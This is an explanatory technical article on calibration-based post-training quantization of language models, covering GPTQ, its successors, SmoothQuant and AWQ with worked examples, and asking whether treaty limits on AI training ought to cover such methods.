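# Calibration-based post-training quantization: is it compression or learning?

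## What is quantization, and why would a treaty on AI training have to classify it?

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers less precisely. A large language model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantization replaces each number with a value from a small fixed set, which takes only 8, 4 or even 3 bits to store. The file becomes several times smaller and, if the quantization is done well, the model answers much as it did before.

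Quantization resembles compression, such as saving a photograph as a smaller JPEG, but many of the better methods also resemble training. They run sample text through the model and use the results to choose its new numbers. Training, too, uses text to change a model's numbers, and several draft international agreements would limit it. Anyone drafting such an agreement therefore has to decide whether its limits apply to quantization.

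### Weights, activations and the two passes

The numbers in the file are the model's weights (treaty drafts tend to call them parameters). Most of them sit in linear layers. To get each output, a linear layer multiplies every number in a list of inputs by a weight and adds up the products. It uses different weights for each output. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, write this as Y = XW, where X holds the inputs, W the weights and Y the outputs. Other papers write WX, which is the same calculation with each matrix's rows and columns swapped.

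Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Unlike the weights, which stay the same whatever a user types, they are computed anew for every input.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, from first to last. The input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot answers a question using only forward passes. After each one, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. People in the field call this inference, or running the model.

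Training needs more than that. It needs a loss, which is a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and finds, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. That quantity is the weight's gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

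new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

For example, a weight of 0.62 with a gradient of 3 becomes 0.59 if the learning rate, which sets how big the steps are, is 0.01. A large training run repeatedly updates all the weights this way. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that use hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of such updates.

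The usual measure of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or one addition. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 175 billion weights does roughly 350 billion FLOP per token. A training step takes about three times as many, because the backward pass takes around twice the work of the forward pass. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip does this work.

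### Rounding five weights by hand

The bit-width is the number of bits that each weight gets. With 16 bits there are 65,536 different patterns to use, with 4 bits only 16, and with 3 bits only 8. The values that a quantized weight may take form the grid, and on an evenly spaced grid the gap between neighbours is the step size. Xiao and colleagues set the step size from the largest number in the group, ignoring its sign:

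step size = largest absolute value ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1), where N is the bit-width

Suppose a layer has five weights: 0.62, −0.35, 0.08, −1.40 and 0.91. At 4 bits, the step size is the largest absolute weight divided by 7, which is 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.20. The grid runs from −1.40 to 1.40 in steps of 0.20. Quantization divides each weight by 0.20, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies it by 0.20.

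| Weight | Divided by 0.20 | Whole number | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 3.10 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| −0.35 | −1.75 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| −1.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −1.40 | none |
| 0.91 | 4.55 | 5 | 1.00 | +0.09 |

The file now stores only the whole numbers and one copy of the step size. This method, called round-to-nearest, is the simplest kind of quantization and uses only the weights as input.

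One large weight can make the grid too coarse for the others. Without the −1.40, the step size here would have been 0.13. Developers address this by giving each small group of weights its own scale. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip company NVIDIA, uses groups of 16. Its grid is also uneven. NVIDIA lists the non-negative values as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are multiplied by the scale to fit each group. The wide gap between 4 and 6 can cause large rounding errors. In NVIDIA's own example, a group holds the weights 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the scale maps 40 to 6, then 30 falls between 4 and 6 and is rounded with a 13% error. If the scale maps 40 to 4, all four weights land exactly on the grid. A program can choose the better scale using only the weights.

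You can't tell from the weights alone how much each rounding error matters. Suppose the activations coming into the layer with the five weights above are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The original layer gives −0.22 and the rounded one gives −0.20, an error of 0.02. If the third activation is 10 instead of 0, the original layer gives 0.58 but the rounded one still gives −0.20. The error is now 0.78, although the weights and the rounding are the same.

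To find out which of these cases is normal for the layer, a developer has to run some text through the model and look at the activations. This text, called the calibration data, is a small sample, usually without labels, that guides the quantization.

### Why developers quantize

The main reason to quantize a model is to save memory. OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model of that size takes up 350 GB, according to Xiao and colleagues. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) gives 326 GB because it counts a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes. Either way, the model needs five GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) with 80 GB of memory each. Frantar and colleagues reduced it to about 63 GB by storing most of its weights in 3 bits each, so that it fit on one GPU.

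The other big reason to quantize a model is speed. A model that writes one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and smaller weights take less time to fetch. On a cheaper type of GPU, Frantar and colleagues cut the time per token from 589 milliseconds to 130, using two GPUs instead of the eight that the original model needed.

Developers still do this with current models. NVIDIA shrank Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 2026 model with 550 billion weights, from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB. That is less than the fourfold reduction that "4-bit" suggests. Rounding harms some layers more than others, so NVIDIA left parts of the model at 8 or 16 bits, for an average of about 5 bits per weight.

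To see what quantization costs in quality, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. The formula takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages over the text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Frantar and colleagues measured OPT-175B's perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to compare round-to-nearest with their own method, GPTQ, which uses calibration data to choose the new weights.

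| OPT-175B | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 bits | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 bits | about 7,300 | 8.68 |

At 4 bits, plain rounding made the model worse than an unquantized OPT model with only 13 billion weights, which scored 10.13. At 3 bits, it made the model unusable. Both methods used the same grid, so the difference between the two columns comes from which grid value each weight was given. GPTQ's calibration data was 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from a web crawl.

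The gap is sometimes much smaller. For BLOOM-176B, a model of about the same size, plain rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity only from 8.11 to 8.37, and GPTQ raised it to 8.21. At 3 bits, though, plain rounding raised it to 571. It seems that developers can often do without calibration data at higher bit-widths but badly need it, or something like it, at very low ones.

### The weight-change test

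Most proposals for international limits on AI restrict training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces this to an assumption among regulators that dangerous capabilities mostly come from training, and warns that the line between training and running a model, which the proposals now depend on, may not stay reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22, but would let people keep using existing AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists proposed outright bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal with a threshold as low as 10^21, and what counts toward a threshold matters more when the threshold is lower.

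All of these rules require a way to distinguish training a model from running one. Scher and colleagues make the same point about inspections, saying that monitoring a chip starts with finding out which of the two it is doing.

A natural test for training is whether the weights changed. Training works by changing a model's weights, whereas a user can ask the model a thousand questions and leave the weight file identical to the last bit. The test also gives an inspector something physical to check, without having to guess what a developer intended.

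Versions of this idea are several years old. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later check for evidence of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests watching for changes to values in memory, because training keeps updating the weights. The report adds that it is unclear how this would work in practice or how reliable it would be. One of the treaty definitions by Scher and colleagues similarly excludes methods that don't alter a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

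Quantization meets this test. Four of the five weights in the worked example changed, and the fifth stayed the same only because it set the scale. In a real model, nearly every weight in the quantized layers changes, because few start exactly on the grid. Yet nobody rounds a model's weights to teach it anything. The size of the changes doesn't obviously distinguish rounding from training. The gradient step took the weight of 0.62 to 0.59 and the rounding took it to 0.60, and you can't tell from either result which process produced it.

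A treaty that exempted everything called quantization would also exempt some training, such as quantization-aware training, in which a developer trains the model by gradient descent while simulating the rounding. With no exemption, the treaty would count quantization as a training run even when it is an ordinary step in preparing a model for use.

Round-to-nearest alone would be easier to classify. It adds no outside information to the model, because the new weights depend only on the old weights and the grid. An inspector with the old and new weight files could repeat the rounding and check that the result matches.

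Calibration data makes the case hard. A method like GPTQ uses text to choose the new weights, so they depend on that text as well as on the original weights, and a different sample could have given different ones. Somebody also has to choose the sample. NVIDIA's (2026) model card for its 4-bit version of ZAI's GLM-5.2 lists seven calibration datasets. Several have "SFT" in their titles, which stands for supervised fine-tuning, a form of training. NVIDIA also states in the card that it did no training for the release.

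That may not be a contradiction, because calibration doesn't always change the weights. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Update for NVFP4 Model conversion to use W4A16 instead of W4A4*, reports that calibration with NVIDIA's tool only sets the activation scales and leaves the stored weights unchanged. In GPTQ, by contrast, the calibration text helps determine the weights. Developers use "calibration" for both, so the word alone isn't enough to decide what a treaty should do.

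The remaining methods use a sample of text to decide the model's new weights. If a developer uses one of them only to make the new model do what the old one did, has the developer compressed the model or trained it?

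## How does GPTQ use calibration data to choose weights?

GPTQ, which some papers call OPTQ, treats quantization as a regression problem and solves it one linear layer at a time. For each layer, it collects statistics on the input activations while the model runs on the calibration text, then picks weights from the quantization grid that keep the layer's outputs close to the original outputs. Many newer methods are variations on GPTQ.

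### The objective

Let W be a layer's original weights, Ŵ its quantized weights and X the activations that enter the layer, with one column for each token of calibration text. GPTQ tries to

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², with every entry of Ŵ on the grid

The layer reconstruction error is the value of this expression, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in WX − ŴX. In the earlier example with five weights, rounding moved the layer's output from −0.22 to −0.20, so that token would add 0.02², or 0.0004, to the error.

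This is least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line to a set of points. A regression chooses coefficients that bring its predictions close to known values. Here the coefficients are the new weights, and the known values are the old weights' outputs. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022), which GPTQ builds on, also describes the problem for each row of weights as ordinary least squares.

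GPTQ's regression differs from those in a statistics course because its known values come from the layer itself. Ordinary training uses an external target, such as the word that actually came next, whereas GPTQ uses a fidelity target, meaning that it fits the new layer to reproduce the old layer's outputs. It never measures how well the model predicts the calibration text.

The other difference is that the new weights must lie on a grid. Without the grid, keeping the old weights would give an error of zero. Even if each weight could only go to the grid value just above or below it, a row of 4,096 weights would have 2^4096 possible roundings. *Qronos* (Zhang, Colbert and colleagues, 2025) classifies the problem as integer least squares, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it exactly at this size. GPTQ computes a good approximate solution instead.

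Each row of W produces one output, so GPTQ can treat each row as a separate regression. If e is the list of changes that quantization makes to a row, the row's error is

e XXᵀ eᵀ = ½ e H eᵀ, where H = 2XXᵀ

H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column for each input to the layer. To fill in the entry for inputs 3 and 7, you multiply the two inputs for each token, add up the products and double the total. Entries on the diagonal are large for inputs that tend to be large. An entry off the diagonal is positive if the two inputs tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. Its sign therefore shows whether errors of the same sign in the two inputs' weights tend to add up or cancel.

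The calibration text affects a layer's new weights only through this table. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, GPTQ condenses its usual sample of 262,144 tokens into 4,096 × 4,096 sums, so two different texts that gave the same sums would give the same weights. Using sums also saves memory, because a program can add each passage's products to a running total and then discard the activations. Zhang, Colbert and colleagues estimate that storing the activations would take over 30 GB for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

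### From Optimal Brain Surgeon to GPTQ

The way GPTQ chooses weights comes from research on pruning, which means deleting weights from a network. In the early 1990s Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They started with a network that training had already brought to a minimum of its error. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change to the weights raises the error only through the curvature, which the Hessian describes. If you delete weight q, the cheapest way to adjust all the weights at once is

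change in weights = −(w_q ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its q-th diagonal entry. The error then rises by w_q² ÷ (2[H⁻¹]_qq). Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the weight with the smallest rise, adjusts the others to make up for it, and repeats. Hassibi and Stork stressed that this works "without the need for gradient descent".

They tried it on a network with nine weights that computed XOR (the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Their method deleted the right weight every time, while deleting the smallest weight sometimes removed one the network needed, and retraining didn't repair the damage. On a slightly larger logic problem, their method kept the accuracy at 100% with 14 weights, where the earlier network had used 58. They also pointed out that the method could fix a weight at any constant instead of zero.

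Three decades later, Frantar, Singh and Alistarh adapted this method to quantization by replacing "set this weight to zero" with "set this weight to its nearest grid value". They called the result Optimal Brain Quantization (OBQ). In the formula, the rounding error w_q − quant(w_q) replaces w_q.

They also applied the formula to the layer reconstruction error instead of the whole network's training error. Hassibi and Stork had to ignore some terms in their approximation, but here the formula is exact because the reconstruction error is quadratic in the weights and is zero before any weight changes. Computing the original Hessian required the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to every weight, whereas computing 2XXᵀ requires only the layer's inputs, which a forward pass provides. GPTQ can therefore use second derivatives without backpropagation.

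Adjusting the other weights can still matter even though the program will round them all later, because an adjusted weight may round to a different grid value. At each step, OBQ rounds the remaining weight whose rounding adds the least error, then adjusts the weights in the row that are still unrounded.

OBQ was slow because it quantized the weights in each row in a different order, so every row needed its own series of inverse matrices. It took about an hour on one GPU for ResNet-50, an image model with 25 million weights. OPT-175B has 7,000 times as many, and OBQ's running time grows faster than the number of weights.

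### The algorithm

GPTQ is OBQ reorganised to run on very large models. The developer first fixes the grid, for example from the smallest and largest weight in each row. GPTQ then does the following for each layer:

1. Run the calibration text through the model as far as this layer and add up H = 2XXᵀ.
2. Add a small constant to every diagonal entry of H (damping).
3. Invert H and compute the Cholesky factor of the inverse. This is a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = H⁻¹.
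4. Take the next column of W, which holds the weights that multiply one particular input, and round each weight in it to the nearest grid value.
5. Spread the error. For a column t that has just gone from w to q, add (q − w) × L_jt ÷ L_tt to the weight in each later column j of the same row.
6. Go back to step 4 until every column is on the grid.

The biggest saving in computation comes from quantizing the columns in the same order for every row. H depends only on the inputs, which all the rows share, so all the rows can use the same inverse. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096. Frantar and colleagues found that OBQ's easiest-first order was only slightly more accurate in large layers. They suspect its advantage is small because it leaves the hardest weights until last, when few other weights remain to compensate for them.

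The order of the columns still matters somewhat. A common choice is to start with the columns whose inputs are largest, so the calibration data can influence the order as well as the adjustments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) justified this order mathematically in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*.

GPTQ also saves time by delaying some updates, a method Frantar and colleagues call lazy batches. If GPTQ updated the whole matrix after every column, the GPU would spend most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. But rounding a column requires only the updates to that column, so updates to distant columns can wait. GPTQ works through 128 columns, updating only that batch, and then applies the combined effect to all the later columns at once. The total arithmetic is the same, but GPTQ runs about ten times faster on very large models.

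The Cholesky factor prevents a numerical failure. OBQ updated the inverse after each weight, and small errors built up. In models with more than a few billion weights, these errors almost certainly ruined the inverse for at least a few layers, which sent the adjustments in the wrong direction. The Cholesky factor contains all the coefficients that step 5 needs, so GPTQ can compute them once at the start with a more stable routine.

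Damping helps with stability too. Frantar and colleagues add 1% of the average diagonal value to each diagonal entry. Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, shows that this is the same as adding made-up samples to the calibration data, each with a small fixed value for one input and zeros for the rest. The inputs in these samples are uncorrelated, so they pull the result toward plain rounding, and with enough damping GPTQ becomes round-to-nearest. A developer can therefore adjust the damping to choose how much the calibration data counts.

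A language model consists of many Transformer blocks, groups of layers with the same structure (six linear layers each in OPT). GPTQ loads one block at a time, so the GPU never has to hold the whole model. After quantizing a block, it runs the calibration data through the quantized version to get the inputs for the next one. Later blocks therefore receive inputs that contain the errors of earlier blocks. Frantar and colleagues found that using these inputs noticeably improved the results.

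### Two weights by hand

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.4 and 0.4, and the grid is the whole numbers. Suppose also that the two inputs are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.8, so that H is proportional to

[[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The overall scale of H makes no difference to the choice, so the error is

e₁² + e₂² + 2 × 0.8 × e₁ × e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the original weights minus the new ones.

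Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0. Then e₁ and e₂ are both 0.4, and the error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.256 = 0.576.

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, which lowers it by 0.4. The inputs usually rise and fall together, so a larger second weight can make up for most of that loss. The coefficient L₂₁ ÷ L₁₁ is −0.8, so step 5 adds (0 − 0.4) × (−0.8) = 0.32 to the second weight, which moves from 0.4 to 0.72 and then rounds to 1. Now e₁ is 0.4 and e₂ is −0.6, so the error is 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.384 = 0.136.

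The second weight ended up further from its original value than plain rounding would have put it, yet the layer's output is more accurate.

If the correlation is −0.8, so that one input tends to be positive when the other is negative, step 5 subtracts 0.32 instead of adding it. The second weight moves to 0.08 and rounds to 0.

| New weights | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation −0.8 |
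|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.576 | 0.064 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.136 | 0.904 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.136 | 0.904 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.296 | 0.144 |

Both cases use the same original weights, grid and algorithm, so the calibration data alone determines whether the second weight is stored as 0 or 1. In general, the second weight moves to 0.4 + 0.4 × correlation, so it rounds up once the correlation passes 0.25. If the correlation is zero, GPTQ spreads no error and gives the same result as round-to-nearest.

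The table also shows a tie at 0.136. If GPTQ had started with the second weight, it would have stored 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The calibration data narrows the set of good answers, but column order can determine which one GPTQ stores.

### The 2022 results

Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in 4.2 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. BLOOM-176B took 3.8 hours, and an OPT model with 13 billion weights took 21 minutes. The calibration passages came from C4, a public collection of web pages. The earlier comparison with round-to-nearest showed that OPT-175B's perplexity stayed close to the original's at both 4 and 3 bits.

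GPTQ was new mostly in the size of the models it could quantize. On ResNet-50 at 3 bits, it reached 74.87% accuracy, slightly below OBQ's 75.24%, but the slower methods couldn't handle models as large as GPTQ could. One of them, ZeroQuant-LKD, which trains each layer to imitate the original, needed about 3 hours for a model with 1.3 billion weights. At that rate, a model with 175 billion weights would take several hundred hours.

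The results were also uneven across model sizes. At 3 bits, the OPT model with 66 billion weights had a perplexity of 14.16, worse than the 10.27 of the model with 30 billion. Frantar and colleagues think this may be because many units in the early layers of the larger model were dead, meaning they did nothing.

### Why rounding one column at a time works

GPTQ works well even though it never changes a weight after rounding it. Zhang, Colbert and colleagues helped explain why by proving that, after each rounding, the remaining weights are exactly those a fresh regression would give, with the weights rounded so far held fixed and the layer's original outputs as the target. GPTQ is therefore equivalent to a series of regressions on the same calibration data, each with one fewer coefficient to fit.

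Also in 2025, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, and Birnick independently proved that GPTQ is the same as an algorithm László Babai published in 1986. Babai's algorithm looks for a point in a lattice that is near a given target. A lattice is the regular pattern of points you get by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed arrows. Finding the lattice point closest to the target is a classic hard problem.

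A row's outputs on all the calibration tokens form a single point in a high-dimensional space. The original weights give the target point, and the points given by all possible sets of whole-number weights form a lattice. The squared distance from a lattice point to the target is the layer reconstruction error. The calibration data determines the lengths of the lattice's basis vectors and the angles between them.

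In the example with two weights, the arrows are both 1 unit long and about 37 degrees apart (the cosine of that angle is 0.8). Points with the same first weight lie 1 unit apart along a line. The lines for different first weights are parallel, with 0.6 units between neighboring lines. Babai's algorithm finds the line nearest the target, moves the target straight onto it, and then finds the nearest point on that line. GPTQ does the same. Rounding the first weight to 0 chooses the line, and changing the second weight from 0.4 to 0.72 moves the target onto it. With more weights, the lines become planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, so the method is called the nearest-plane algorithm.

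This picture gives a limit on the error. The target can be at most half a gap from the nearest line, and then at most half a gap from the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras, the error in the example can't exceed 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, whatever the two original weights were. The actual error was 0.24² + 0.28² = 0.136. Round-to-nearest has a worse limit, because its error with the same inputs can reach 0.9 when both weights are halfway between grid values. For a row of n weights, the limit on GPTQ's error is

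error ≤ ¼ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²)

where d₁ is the gap between planes at the first step, d₂ the gap at the next step, and so on. If the original weights are spread evenly between the grid values, Chen and colleagues show that the average error is a third of this limit.

The guarantee covers only one layer's outputs on the calibration data, not the whole model or any other text. It also fails if weights are clipped. A real grid has a largest and a smallest value, and step 5 can push a weight outside that range. GPTQ then has to use the nearer of those two values, however far it is from the weight.

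Chen and colleagues argue that clipping hardly matters for the newest 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, whose small groups let each scale fit the largest weight. I think this is too optimistic for MXFP4. Its scales must be powers of two, and *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard rule for choosing them can leave a group's largest value anywhere up to 8 on a grid that ends at 6. The limit above also assumes an evenly spaced grid, which neither format has.

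### GPTQ and its successors in 2026

GPTQ is still the baseline that new methods have to beat. *G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) calls GPTQ and its variants the "de facto standard". Much of the recent work tries to fix a weakness in GPTQ's objective.

GPTQ's weakness is that it doesn't correct the errors that build up from earlier layers. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2 and received an input of 1 in the original model, so its output was 2. After the earlier layers are quantized, the input is only 0.8. GPTQ compares the new weight with the old one on this altered input, so the target output is 1.6. Restoring the original output of 2 would take a weight of 2.5.

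GPTAQ and Qronos, both from 2025, aim to match the original output. *KronQ* (2026) describes GPTAQ as GPTQ with a correction for this drift in the inputs. According to Birnick, Qronos amounts to an ordinary regression followed by GPTQ. The regression finds the weights that best reproduce the original outputs from the altered inputs, ignoring the grid, and GPTQ then rounds those weights. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Qronos would give the same result as GPTQ if the earlier layers had caused no drift.

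This makes Qronos look a bit more like training than GPTQ does. Without the quantization grid for one layer, GPTQ would leave that layer's weights unchanged, but Qronos would still change the 2 to 2.5. But the target is still the original model's output, and neither method needs a backward pass.

The correction helps most at very low bit-widths. Zhang, Colbert and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, which has a perplexity of 5.9 before quantization. At 2 bits, perplexity was 10.4 with GPTQ, 9.6 with GPTAQ and 9.3 with Qronos. With three possible values per weight, it was 43.3 with GPTQ, 35.3 with GPTAQ and 18.0 with Qronos.

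Correcting for inherited error isn't guaranteed to help, however. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, disproved a published claim that it never makes the final output worse. The inherited error and a layer's own rounding error sometimes cancel, so removing one leaves the other uncancelled. In experiments on two models with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits, correcting for half of the inherited error beat no correction in every test. But tuning the strength of the correction to lower the loss on one sample of text didn't reliably lower the loss on new text.

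No method is clearly best for the 4-bit formats that current chips support. Frumkin and colleagues compared the methods on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, quantizing both weights and activations. They measured average accuracy on five common-sense reasoning tests.

| Average gain over round-to-nearest | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 1.32 points | 0.78 points |
| Qronos | 1.03 points | 0.88 points |

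GPTQ was part of the best recipe for five of the six models in MXFP4, and Qronos was part of the best recipe for five of the six in NVFP4. Round-to-nearest was never part of the best recipe. The gains over round-to-nearest are small compared with the collapse it caused in OPT-175B at 3 bits, and they tended to shrink as the models got larger. A developer who uses NVFP4 could skip weight calibration and lose, on average, less than one point on these tests.

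Other successors replace GPTQ's layer-by-layer objective with one that accounts for more of the model. GuidedQuant weights the Hessian by how much each output affects the final loss. G2PTQ's objective is to match the output of a whole Transformer block or, for the last block, the model's predicted probabilities. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B, quantizing only the weights. The table gives the average perplexity, with the most accurate version of G2PTQ in the last row.

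| Llama 3 8B | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4.77 | 23.77 | about 1.5 million |
| GPTQ | 4.33 | 4.99 | 18.11 |
| GPTAQ | 4.30 | 4.87 | 12.60 |
| GuidedQuant | 4.29 | 4.83 | 13.03 |
| G2PTQ | 4.27 | 4.75 | 9.18 |

At 4 bits, all the methods that use calibration data are within 0.06 of each other. GPTQ and G2PTQ are also close on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much larger recent model with 125 billion weights. The model answered 78.28% of questions correctly before quantization, and at 4 bits it answered 77.55% correctly with GPTQ and 77.95% with G2PTQ.

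The extra accuracy takes more time and memory. For a model with 8 billion weights, this version of G2PTQ took 2.24 hours and 12.5 GB of memory, while GPTQ took 0.43 hours and 4.6 GB. Much of the difference comes from backward passes through each block, which GPTQ doesn't need.

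## What do SmoothQuant and AWQ take from the data?

SmoothQuant and AWQ run calibration text through the model, as GPTQ does, but they use much simpler measurements. GPTQ uses a table of how every pair of a layer's inputs varies together. SmoothQuant uses only the largest value of each input, and AWQ mainly uses each input's average size. Both methods rescale the layer based on these measurements, then round it in the ordinary way.

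### Activation outliers

GPTQ compresses only the weights. SmoothQuant rounds both the weights and the activations to 8 bits, so that the chip can multiply whole numbers, which is faster. Doing this naively makes large models much less accurate. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on OPT-175B, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 66.9% to 35.5%.

The cause is a small number of very large activations. A channel is one input to a layer, together with all the weights that multiply it. In OPT models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few channels have activations about 100 times larger than most of the others, and they are the same channels for every token. These outliers set the step size for the whole layer. Eight bits give 256 levels, so a channel whose values are 100 times smaller than the outliers can use only two or three of them.

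In a simulation, giving each channel its own step size kept OPT-66B at 69.4% accuracy, against 69.5% for the original model. But a layer's output is a sum over all its channels, and the chip's fast integer arithmetic can only add them up if they share a step size.

Newer models have milder outliers. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tried naive 8-bit rounding on several models, and only OPT-6.7B performed much worse afterward. Command R, with 35 billion weights, performed almost as well as before, so size alone doesn't explain the outliers. Researchers still use SmoothQuant at lower precision, though. *MixFP4* (2026), which proposes a 4-bit format, includes SmoothQuant in its experiments.

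### How SmoothQuant works

SmoothQuant divides each channel's activations by a number s and multiplies the channel's weights by the same number:

Y = XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s)W)

Here diag(s) is a table with one factor per channel on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^α ÷ max|W_j|^(1−α)

The calibration text supplies max|X_j|, the largest activation in channel j, and the model supplies max|W_j|, the largest weight. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the rounding difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. At α = 1, all the channels have the same largest activation, and the weights become hard to round. At α = 0, the formula no longer depends on the calibration data.

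Take a layer with two channels and one output, and let α be 0.5:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 2 | 100 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| s | √(2 ÷ 0.5) = 2 | √(100 ÷ 0.25) = 20 |
| Largest activation after rescaling | 1 | 5 |
| Weight after rescaling | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a token has activations of 1.1 and −80. The original layer gives 1.1 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.25 = −19.45, and the rescaled layer gives 0.55 × 1 − 4 × 5 = −19.45. The two layers compute the same function until something is rounded.

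The two layers give different results once the activations are rounded to 8 bits. In the original layer the step size is 100 ÷ 127, or 0.79, so the 1.1 becomes 0.79, an error of 28%. In the rescaled layer the step size is 0.039, so the 0.55 becomes 0.551, an error of 0.2%. But the weights, which differed by a factor of two in the original layer, differ by a factor of five in the rescaled one.

The division usually adds no computation when the model runs, because the developer can build it into the preceding layer's parameters. This is a problem for the weight-change test, because SmoothQuant can use data to change the weights of two neighbouring layers before any rounding, and the model still computes exactly what it did before.

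Xiao and colleagues measured the activations on 512 random sentences from the Pile, a large pretraining dataset, and used the same factors for every test. They chose α with a grid search (trying a few values and keeping the best) on part of the Pile's validation set, which gave 0.5 for the OPT and BLOOM models and 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more outliers. For OPT-175B, values between 0.4 and 0.6 gave good accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. A developer who chose α by a score like that would be using an external target, but only to set one number.

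The calibration sentences can also be used to fix the step size for the activations in advance, which is called static quantization. Dynamic quantization instead computes a step size from each new input. Static quantization is faster but depends more on the calibration sample. When SmoothQuant was used with static quantization, OPT-175B scored 66.8% on the seven tests, almost its original score, but BLOOM-176B lost 0.8 points on a similar set. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the activations in calibration and those in the tests.

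### How AWQ works

Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) uses the same rescaling, but to protect the weights that matter most. It leaves the activations at 16 bits and rounds only the weights, usually to 3 or 4 bits.

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for those weights by rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits while keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits. They chose the 1% in three ways.

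| Channels kept at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All (original model) | 10.86 |
| None (round-to-nearest) | 23.54 |
| 1% at random | 24.23 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| 1% with the largest activations | 11.39 |

Choosing which channels to keep by the size of their weights barely helped, while choosing them by the size of their activations recovered nearly all of the loss. As before, a rounding error does more harm when a large activation multiplies it. Keeping just 0.1% of the channels, chosen by activation size, brought perplexity down to 11.58.

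Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ scales up the important weights instead. The first worked example shows why this helps. Its five weights had a step size of 0.20, so the weight of 0.08 rounded to 0. When that weight's activation was 10, the layer's output was off by 0.78. Doubling the weight to 0.16 and halving its activation to 5 keeps its correct contribution to the output at 0.8. The weight now rounds to 0.20 and contributes 1.0, and the layer's total error falls to 0.22.

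Rounding changes a weight by about a quarter of a step on average, whatever the weight's size. If you multiply a weight by s before rounding and divide its activation by s, the rounding error's effect on the output shrinks by a factor of s.

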